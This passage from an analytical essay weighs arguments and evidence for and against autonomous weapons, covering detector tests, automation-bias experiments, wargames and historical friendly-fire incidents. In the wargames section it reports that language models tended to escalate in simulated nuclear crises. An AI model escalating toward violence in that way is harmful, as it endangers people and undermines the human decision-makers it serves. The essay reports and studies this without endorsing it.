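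The argument gives more support to the narrow claim. The maker of a patrol drone has a reason to include tanks in its target profile, because tanks are usually lawful targets, but that is not a reason to destroy a particular tank on a particular road today. By contrast, even the helicopter crew had detected something before they fired the torpedo.

Purves and his co-authors accept that if autonomous weapons could be expected to reduce civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this might well outweigh their objection that the machines don't act for the right reasons. They don't say how small the reduction would have to be for the objection to outweigh it.

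### Mercy and restraint

The law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters who have not surrendered and are not out of action, but it does not oblige them to. The philosopher Michael Walzer retells a story from Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They debated whether to kill him, then decided to scare him away.

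Alex Leveringhaus (2018) builds an argument on this kind of restraint:

1. An enemy soldier is a fellow human being with one life to live, and sparing him can be good even when killing him is lawful.
2. Only someone who is free not to fire can spare him.
3. A machine that attacks whatever fits its instructions has no such freedom.
4. Leaving the use of force to machines therefore removes something valuable from war, even if they obey the law perfectly.

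The soldiers' sergeant at Anzio thought they should have killed the man, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant because the man they spared might have killed someone later, and if enough soldiers behaved this way, their army would lose the war, which would be bad if it was defending its country. Heller also thinks mercy is too rare to matter much, citing figures from the Vietnam War that about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. That figure is weak evidence about mercy, since the rest may have been frightened or had nobody to shoot at. Birnbacher asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander could in principle show mercy, if nobody has any real hope that he will.

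The argument is also weaker for long-range weapons. A soldier can spare a man he sees in front of him, but a crew firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away can't. Replacing such a rocket with an autonomous weapon therefore removes little chance for mercy, while replacing infantry with robots could remove much more.

Human Rights Watch says that compassion also protects civilians. Heller replies that most civilian deaths in combat are accidents or mistakes. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion doesn't help a civilian whom a soldier has mistaken for a fighter.

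Having a person decide may help when the order itself is criminal. Purves and his co-authors argue that a soldier can refuse to take part in a massacre, while a machine that cannot make moral judgements has no basis for refusing. Heller answers that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, whoever gives the order. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed requiring two people's permission to change such rules. But a government that wanted a massacre would leave the rule out, or find two people willing to change it. Without the machines, it would need many willing soldiers. Heller is right that soldiers often obey criminal orders, but the government still has to persuade them, and autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle.

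Even careful planning doesn't prevent the loss of mercy, because nobody can decide in advance to spare someone they haven't seen. A person who watches the attack and can call it off would preserve the chance of mercy without having to approve each target. Requiring such a person goes further than the narrow claim, but not as far as the wide one.

### Respect between enemies

Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, starts from an idea of the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Even when we are trying to kill someone, Nagel argued, we must treat them as a person, and what we do must express an attitude towards them and not just towards the situation. Sparrow thinks the rule of distinction reflects this. An attacker who asks whether a stranger is a civilian accepts that the stranger may have a right to be left alone. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument runs:

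1. Attackers must relate to the people they attack as one person to another.
2. This requires someone to decide whether the target should live or die.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody decides that.
4. The attack is therefore disrespectful, even if the target was lawful.

Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument. The robot may just be a tool that an officer uses to kill someone, in which case the relationship is between the officer and the victim. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know whom she will kill, and someone who lays a mine cannot know. If they can still respect their victims, so can the person who launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow notes that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about mines. He also thinks a robot becomes harder to see as a mere tool the more independent judgement its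 makers claim for it. Still, he accepts that some autonomous weapons in development probably are just tools.

Sparrow therefore offers another argument, based on convention. Soldiers who mutilate an enemy's corpse cause the dead man no suffering, yet most people agree it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Customs vary on what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is much less open to change. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill is similar. Most people already feel that it shows profound disrespect for the value of a human life, and he argues that this shared understanding helps make it disrespectful. He supports a treaty banning autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, and points out that people once considered chemical weapons legitimate too.

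Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a crewed helicopter or a robot fires it. Sparrow answers that if the robot is merely the commander's tool, as they claim, then the commander kills by sending a robot, and that is the means of killing we have to judge.

This is a good answer, but the argument depends on how people happen to feel. Sparrow acknowledges that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might prefer. If people became used to robots in war, killing someone with one might no longer express disrespect. Surveys that find many people share the feeling do not show that it is justified.

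If we treat the weapon as a tool, Sparrow's first argument does little to rule out planned attacks. His second could apply to them, since people who are disgusted by killer robots may not care whether a commander chose the valley. But his definition of autonomous weapons excludes simple automatic systems such as the Phalanx. It covers only weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, we can't be entirely sure what they will attack and why.

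Another view is that respect requires attackers to risk their own lives. Ulgen argues that an army that sends a machine in a soldier's place values the soldier's dignity above the target's. Heller replies that this would also condemn snipers and high-altitude bombing. He cites Strawser's principle that commanders should not order soldiers to take unnecessary lethal risks. Heller's reply is convincing, because exposing soldiers to danger does not lessen the harm to the people they kill.

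### Objects with people inside them

All these arguments are about killing people. Heyns limits his discussion to force against human beings, and dignity and mercy are not owed to an incoming missile or an unattended radar. The arguments therefore don't apply when the Phalanx shoots down a missile, but they do when its target is an aircraft with a pilot.

Many military targets have people inside. If it is wrong to kill a man because a machine matched his outline to a profile, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable to kill four men because a machine matched the outline of their tank. Killing the crew may even be worse, because the profile describes only the vehicle and not the people in it.

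An attacker who knows that a tank has a crew also knows that they will probably die, even if the attack is aimed at the tank. The crew could try to get out, but they may get no warning. The ICRC has legal reasons for limiting autonomous weapons to military objects, but these are no reason to think that a tank crew has less dignity than a soldier on foot. Critics who rely on dignity must either oppose autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles too or explain why the vehicle makes a difference.

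This matters because machines may be best at recognising crewed vehicles. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons could be very reliable against tanks, ships and aircraft in a limited area, perhaps more reliable than people. If so, objections about accuracy will be weak, and anyone who objects to these attacks will have to rely mainly on moral arguments.

### The case for using the machines

Arkin, who also works on developing these weapons, makes the best-known moral argument in their favour. He thinks that robots could one day behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can take more risks to make sure of a target. Better sensors would help it see, and it would combine information from many sources quickly. It would not act out of fear or anger, and would not have human cognitive biases. His argument can be set out like this:

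1. The right standard for a weapon is how soldiers behave in the same situation, not perfection.
2. Soldiers often behave badly. Arkin points to the attitudes and conduct of US troops in Iraq.
3. Autonomous weapons could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.
4. An army that refused to use them would then cause civilian deaths that it could have avoided.
5. Refusing to use them would be wrong.

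Heller thinks it would also be illegal, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians. Heyns, despite his objections, wrote in his 2013 report that there could be an obligation to use such machines if they complied with the law better than people. By 2017, he no longer accepted full autonomy even on that condition, though he called human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low". MacIntosh thinks most people would choose a morally good robot over a bad human who would kill someone who did not deserve to die.

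Deptula points out in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that aircraft without crews can usually stay over an area longer, which gives them more time to observe a target before attacking. He adds that greater accuracy allows smaller warheads, or none at all. When he commanded the enforcement of a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, he had crews use bombs without explosives against air-defence weapons that Iraq had placed near protected sites. This is a good example of accuracy protecting civilians, but it doesn't show that a machine should choose the target.

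Critics accept some of the advantages Arkin lists, but deny that they require autonomy:

| Advantage claimed for the machine | Reply |
|---|---|
| It can take risks to make sure of a target | A remotely operated vehicle can too |
| It has better sensors and combines information faster | It can pass the results to a person, who decides |
| It feels no fear or anger | Remote operators are out of danger, which removes many of the pressures on soldiers |
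| It has no human biases | Its software may reproduce the biases of the people who made it, as Deptula acknowledges |

Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the law forbids. Sparrow doubts that it could work in complicated surroundings. A badly wounded soldier lying alone can look much like one waiting in ambush, and a warship whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat may look normal on radar. Arkin would also let a human operator monitor the machine's reasoning and step in, while other writers would have the machine refer hard cases to a human. Sparrow replies that recognising a hard case takes the same judgement as resolving it, so an army that cannot trust a machine's moral judgement cannot rely on it to identify those cases.

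### Is it enough to do better than soldiers?

Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard. Soldiers are able and free not to attack civilians, so we can demand that they never do it deliberately or negligently, even though some will. An officer who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Heyns disagrees, at least on whether machines can target properly. He thinks perfect compliance is too high a standard for a machine, because people don't meet it either.

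Heyns is right that a commander choosing between two imperfect ways of carrying out the same lawful attack is not negligent for picking the one likely to kill fewer civilians. But that doesn't excuse a commander who skipped a check that would have spared the civilians altogether.

Some supporters appeal to what civilians want. Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on al-Qaeda to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Sparrow doesn't think a similar preference for autonomous weapons would justify using them. People may rationally choose the smaller of two dangers, but if armed forces will impose one or the other anyway, their consent is in effect coerced.

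Arkin's comparison also assumes that the machine replaces a soldier who would otherwise have attacked. Suppose soldiers make 20 attacks in an area and wrongly kill civilians in two of them, or 10%. Machines halve the error rate to 5%, but they are so cheap and safe to use that the army makes 100 attacks, and wrongly kills civilians in five of them instead of two. Deptula expects cheaper uncrewed aircraft to be available in larger numbers, though he thinks this will deter wars. Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make it easier for states to go to war. He rejects the other objections, and sees this one as an objection to modern warfare in general.

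Asaro's simpler answer to Arkin is that if a machine can tell civilians from fighters better than a soldier can, the army should use it to advise the soldier. Where there is time and a working radio link, this would keep most of the machine's advantages and still leave a person who could refuse to attack. Using the machine as an adviser would not help a submarine that has to stay silent to avoid detection, or a ship's crew with only seconds to stop a missile. In those cases, Arkin's argument remains a serious objection to the wide claim.

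Heller worries that a person supervising an attack would bring back the tiredness, bias and time pressure that the machine was meant to remove. He prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful target in advance, without hurry, and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission. This is a form of planning, and it would rule out machine attacks on targets of opportunity that nobody had considered.

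## What experiments and tests show

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons depends on machines recognising targets at least as well as soldiers do. Asaro's alternative, in which the machine only advises a soldier, depends on the soldier noticing when the advice is wrong. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions. Others have used wargames and simulations to study whether crises escalate faster when machines make some of the decisions.

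### Vehicles under nets and branches

A detector is software that finds and names objects in a picture. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch research institute TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types under branches, nets or multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface but leaves most of its outline visible.

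The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on those seven types without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Branches lowered the score most (to 54.1), followed by nets (to 60.4), because both break up the edges and shapes that detectors rely on. Multi-spectral camouflage lowered it only to 75.4.

The score, called mean average precision, combines how well the detector identifies each vehicle's type with how accurately it marks the vehicle's position, so 56.8 does not mean that it missed 43% of the vehicles. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to find. It was harder to tell similar types apart, such as the German Leopard 2 and American M1A2 tanks. That matters in a war where only one side uses Leopards. The researchers tested the detector only on military vehicles, so the results don't show how often it would mistake a tractor for a tank.

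The team recovered part of the loss by using image-editing software to add fake camouflage to the training photographs. When a quarter of the photographs had fake camouflage, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and the detector still did well on uncovered ones. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised the score to 62.6, so some of the benefit came from training the detector on partly hidden vehicles.

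The remedy worked best for camouflage that the editing software could imitate. The software could not reproduce multi-spectral camouflage convincingly, and its fake pictures did not improve the detector's score on real multi-spectral camouflage. After the team tuned the software on 14 pairs of example pictures and doubled the share of fakes, that score reached 79.8, but the overall score fell back to 64.9.

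A developer can therefore prepare a detector for camouflage it foresees, but the enemy chooses the camouflage and can change it after the weapon is in service. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses similar software for the opposite purpose, designing patterns that blend a vehicle into the surrounding buildings, grass or water while keeping its shape.

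Stein and colleagues used a small set of pictures from the internet and a single detector. An army with a large secret collection of images might do much better, but outsiders can't check because so little testing is public. Published tests also tend to leave out battlefield conditions. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) points out that earlier tests of CLIP, a widely used image-recognition model, mostly degraded the whole picture evenly, for instance with noise or blur, which is a different problem from recognizing a vehicle half hidden by a hedge.

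Decoys are a different problem, because a weapon can recognise a decoy's features correctly and still attack the wrong thing. Leys suggests in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that a militant group could put a targeting radar on the roof of a school to trick a Harpy into attacking it. The radar signal would be real, so the Harpy would be working as its makers intended. A better detector would not prevent the attack, because someone would have to know that the building was a school.

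Vehicle type is also the easy part of recognising a lawful target. A Leopard 2 keeps the same shape, and a researcher can check the label on a photograph of one against a manual. Surrender, injury and civilian status are harder to sense because they can depend on intentions and circumstances that a picture doesn't show. That also makes it hard to label photographs for training or testing the software. Public results on surrender, injury and civilian status seem to be much scarcer than results on vehicles, so the claim that machines will soon handle these cases better than soldiers is mostly a prediction.

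### One thousand vehicles

Even a good detector can be dangerous in an area with many civilians. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. In an area with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, it would flag about 19 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones. In an area that planners chose because almost no civilians are left there, with 20 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, it would still flag about 19 military vehicles but probably no civilian ones. The same arithmetic applies to any detector.

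| | Ordinary area | Cleared area |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 20 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 980 | 10 |
| Military vehicles flagged (95%) | 19 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (2%) | about 20 | 0.2 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are civilian | about 51% | about 1% |

In the ordinary area, a drone that attacked everything it flagged would hit slightly more civilian vehicles than military ones. In the cleared area, about one in a hundred of its targets would be civilian. The same software would wrongly flag 2% of civilian vehicles in both areas, which is about 20 of the 980 in the ordinary area but an average of only 0.2 of the 10 in the cleared area.

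The drone would have to wrongly flag about one civilian vehicle in 5,000, instead of one in 50, to do as well in the ordinary area as in the cleared one. Engineers might take years to make the software a hundred times more reliable, if they managed it at all. Planners can get the same reduction in false flags by choosing a different valley. Even in the cleared area, the drone would wrongly flag an average of 0.2 civilian vehicles per mission, so nearly one mission in five would still flag at least one.

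Camouflage makes the results in the ordinary area worse. If nets reduced the drone's detection rate for military vehicles from 95% to 60%, it would flag 12 military vehicles alongside the same 20 civilian ones. The engineers could make the software less strict to catch more vehicles under nets, but it would then flag more civilian vehicles too.

Errors also tend to cluster. A rate of 2% is an average over all the civilian vehicles in a test, and the drone might misidentify a particular make of combine harvester nearly every time. In harvest season, the error rate on a farm road could be far above 2%, and a unit that relied on the average would underestimate it.

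If nobody planned an attack, nobody knows which column of the table applies to it. The detector's test results can't show this, because it depends on where the attack happens. This is good evidence for the narrow claim but weaker evidence for the wide one, since the drone makes few mistakes in the cleared area even without a person approving each target.

A defender of the wide claim could reply that a person should check the flagged vehicles anyway. In the ordinary area, that person would get 39 alerts and have to reject about half.

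### When people can check the answer

How well people judge a machine's advice depends heavily on whether they have anything to check it against. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, less than the twenty seconds reported for Lavender. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

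People changed their answers 23% of the time. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer after an AI's advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator trust AI more without making them better at spotting errors, though the study did not test any courses.

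Changing an answer could be the right choice, because half the advice was right. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgement, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by switching to another guess. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than chance.

People with military training were less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice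 in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was an AI or a human. This description made little difference to the young civilians.

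The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as civilians (45.1%). This figure probably doesn't measure only rejected advice, because it seems to include cadets who kept a first answer that already matched the advice. The researchers say they looked at trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of those rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the study counts 516 trials. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

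There are other reasons to be cautious about comparing the cadets with the civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were Americans who volunteered for a small amount of course credit, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Most importantly, the cadets were tested in a classroom, and their results may not hold for officers on the tenth night of an air campaign. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want to repeat the experiment with mid- and late-career officers.

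### When people cannot check it

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants almost nothing to check a robot's answers against. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. The robot gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

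In two experiments, a robot that described itself as fallible gave random answers. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds 58.3% of the time in the laboratory (135 people) and 67.3% of the time online (423 people). Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Making the robot look and act more human made only a small difference. Online participants changed their minds 65.1% of the time when the disagreement came from a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box, and 67.9% of the time when it came from a talking humanoid.

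People did not obey the robot blindly. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who gave in, and people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and following it would have been sensible if that had been true. But they were wrong to assume that a machine built to process images must be good at the task, and they could not discover this during the experiment because nobody told them afterwards whether their answers had been right.

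Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and they recommend tests with soldiers and police. Their rates are also hard to compare with the cadets' 8.3%, because they cover only rounds in which the robot disagreed, while the West Point figure seems to include trials in which the cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a cadet could look at the shape of the wing, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer who sees only a label and a confidence score on a screen is closer to the participants' position than to the cadet's.

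Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an earlier study of meal planning. They may help less here, because Holbrook's participants had already given their own answer, with as much time as they wanted, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. In real targeting, the software usually proposes a target first and the officer reviews it, which probably makes independent judgement even harder.

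People seem warier when the advice is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, found that participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following its advice blindly. But people's own explanations are weak evidence about what influenced them. Targeting software also rarely offers moral advice. It might label an object a rocket launcher, and a reviewer who would never let a computer decide whether to kill may readily accept that label.

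Better software won't necessarily solve the problem, because reviewers can get used to approving alerts that are almost always correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### What a poor reviewer is worth

Even if people often approve a machine's mistakes, Holbrook's experiments don't support the conclusion that an army should stop asking them. The robot in these experiments answered at random and was right half the time. Participants did slightly better even though it had badly misled them, with an overall accuracy of roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online. These figures average the rounds where the robot disagreed with participants and those where it agreed. When it agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer,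 so their accuracy presumably stayed about the same.

The case for removing people would be stronger if the machine were very accurate, because people sometimes reject correct information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Showing that an army should remove the reviewer would require comparing a machine alone with the same machine and a trained reviewer who has enough time and a second source, and none of these experiments made that comparison.

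The experiments do show that a reviewer in poor conditions is a weak safeguard. The drone in the ordinary area flagged about 20 civilian vehicles. A reviewer who approved two-thirds of them, roughly the rate at which Holbrook's online participants gave in, would let the drone attack 13. One who approved 8%, like the cadets, would let it attack one or two. Those rates come from very different tasks, so these figures are not forecasts. But in the cleared area the drone flagged an average of only 0.2 civilian vehicles before any review.

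A reviewer who catches a third of the mistakes is better than none if everything else stays the same, but a commander who believes that somebody checks every target may send the drone to a busier road. The extra mistakes there could easily outnumber the ones the reviewer catches, so armies shouldn't treat a reviewer's approval as a substitute for choosing the area carefully.

This is a problem for the wide claim, because Holbrook's participants each made 12 decisions of the kind it requires. Requiring a human decision protects people only if a real check is also required.

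### Wargames and simulated leaders

Another worry is that removing people could turn a crisis into a war, or a small war into a large one. An article from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, distinguishes two ways this can happen. Escalation is accidental if it results from something nobody intended, such as a weapon firing by mistake. It is inadvertent if someone acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other side to see the action as an escalation.

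For its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve. In the game of chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows that only they can swerve. Giving weapons more freedom to fire could send a similar message, but only because doing so is dangerous.

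RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between countries, especially attempts to de-escalate. It called the study exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. One wargame can show that a path to escalation exists, but not how often real crises would follow it. The result also depends on what the designers assumed about the machines, many of which did not exist.

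More recent experiments replace the human players with language models. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, ran the same game with simulated players, and found that the two groups behaved differently. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a preprint by Payne, leading models faced each other in simulated nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this testing to scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

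Payne's models tended to escalate. He suggests that part of the cause may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls this hypothesis reasonable, but argues that the results mostly show how language models behave in games and are of little use for predicting how nuclear crises between people would go.

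The simulations provide even less evidence about autonomous weapons. A simulated president reads a description of a crisis and chooses among threats, concessions and attacks. The patrol drone in the earlier examples can't choose to escalate, because it has no information about the crisis. The simulations are a good reason for governments not to rely on a language model for strategic advice, but neither the narrow nor the wide claim is about advice.

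### A shot that nobody planned

A drone can make a crisis worse even if its software doesn't take the crisis into account. Leys (2020) considers tense periods before fighting starts, when rival forces patrol close to each other. If an uncrewed system mistook a routine air patrol for an attack and shot down one of the aircraft, killing the pilot, the other government couldn't easily tell whether someone had ordered the shot. It might not believe an apology that blamed the software, and it could conclude that a war had begun and strike back.

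Better target recognition would not prevent every case of this kind. An enemy tank on its own side of the border fits the same target profile before a war as during one, but before the war it is not a lawful target. The drone could identify the tank correctly and still start a war by destroying it. Whether to attack at all is a political decision, and an officer planning an attack has at least some chance to raise it with superiors. If a machine attacks a target of opportunity by itself, nobody has considered whether there should be an attack.

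Leys describes a similar danger at the end of a war. In January 1815, British troops attacked New Orleans because neither army knew their governments had already signed a peace treaty. Radio has made that mistake less likely for human soldiers. But armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep fighting after the enemy jams their communications, and that jamming would also block news of a ceasefire.

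Two autonomous forces could also trigger attacks from each other. In 2010, competing trading programs helped push the Dow Jones share index down about 10% within minutes. On Amazon, two pricing programs raised their prices in response to each other until a textbook about flies was priced at $23.7 million. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, from a Washington research institute, reports a common fear that weapons could escalate in a similar way, in a "flash war". CNAS (2021), from another Washington institute, adds that governments under competitive pressure might hand control to machines despite knowing the risk, and might then find the fighting hard to stop. Two enemies have no shared authority that can switch off both sides' weapons the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

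Leys knew of no flash war that had happened. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, warns of a great deal of hype about how far military AI will transform deterrence. Governments can also choose not to retaliate. When Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in January 2020 and killed nobody, the United States did not respond in kind. A government might also choose not to retaliate for an attack on an empty drone, though an attack that killed a crew would be harder to ignore.

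People can start wars by mistake too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its crew had been out of contact with their command for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45°C, and they thought the Americans were trying to kill them. They had nuclear torpedoes and permission to use them without asking Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, believed the ships were not really attacking and refused his consent to use the torpedoes.

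Leys uses the story to ask what a computer would have done in his place. The story supports having a person decide at the last moment, because Moscow's prior permission would have allowed the torpedo to be fired. But the crew came close to firing it because they were exhausted and afraid of dying, and neither would have been a factor on an uncrewed submarine.

That is why Leys thinks autonomous weapons could make crises safer if they follow the right rules. One of his proposals would require such weapons, in some circumstances, to let the other side hit them before they fire back. Losing an uncrewed patrol boat this way would cost money but no lives, and the delay would give both governments a chance to find out what happened. People would have to set that rule before the boat left port. The rule would not work for a crewed ship with a Phalanx, because the crew might not survive the first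 missile.

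## What the record of weapons in use shows

Armed forces mostly keep tight limits on the autonomous weapons they already own. According to the ICRC, some use barriers to keep civilians away from the weapons, and almost all the weapons have an operator who can intervene. Landmines are the oldest exception, and drones in Ukraine may be the newest.

### Guns that defend ships

Crews switch the Phalanx to automatic mode when they expect an attack. In January 2024, the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers a mile in about six seconds, too little time for an officer to look at a screen, think and give an order.

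Leaving a ship's Phalanx gun off can also be deadly. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at USS Stark in the Persian Gulf while the ship's Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors.

The Phalanx gun has also caused accidents. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso kept firing at a target drone as it fell towards the sea, and some of the rounds killed an officer on the bridge of USS Iwo Jima. In 1991 another ship's Phalanx fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar, and hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The two crew members ejected safely, and investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early.

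A rule that someone must approve every shot might not have prevented that last accident, since someone did give the order. In all three cases, it would have helped to plan how to keep friendly ships and aircraft clear before letting the gun fire. Three accidents in more than forty years is a good record, but the gun is switched off most of the time, so the record is little guide to what would happen if crews left it on for weeks in a busy strait.

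### Patriot and Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen. On 23 March one battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery was also still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so they had less information about what else was in the air.

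On 2 April the Patriot system falsely reported a ballistic missile, and a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). By his account, an officer told the crew to make their launchers ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, this caused it to fire without anyone giving the order.

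The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. Its figures also help explain how a system that worked well against missiles could be dangerous to aircraft. Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently with success, but they also destroyed two allied aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Iraqi air force did not fly at all, so nearly everything on the radar screens was friendly, much like the civilian traffic in the earlier example of the thousand vehicles.

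On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain made the decision in less than four minutes, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. His crew had told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The ship's recordings later showed that its combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The crew had misread the data under stress.

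Defenders of autonomous weapons have good reason to cite the Vincennes, because requiring a human decision did not save the airliner. But a machine would not necessarily have saved it either. Flight 655 had taken off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and software that treated every departure from there as hostile would only have fired sooner. The most useful information was in a published timetable, where a sailor reportedly looked for the flight and missed it. Someone could have put the morning's airline departures on the ship's displays before the ship went near a gunboat.

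### Mines

Soldiers who lay an anti-personnel mine don't know who will step on it, or when. They can plan a minefield by choosing the ground, mapping it and fencing it off. But after the fighting moves on, villagers may take the fence posts for firewood and the map may be lost, while the mines can still explode decades later. By estimates from the mid-1990s, mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians.

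Governments first tried to regulate mines without banning them. A 1980 protocol restricted where forces could lay them, and a stricter version in 1996 required armies to fence and monitor some minefields and to set other mines to destroy or deactivate themselves. Campaigners had argued that such rules would fail because mines were cheap and many of the groups that used them would never map where they laid them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities founded in 1992, pressed for a complete ban. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the usual forum, where any single government could block agreement. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The ICRC counts the ban as a case of states moving from restrictions to a full prohibition once they had seen the consequences.

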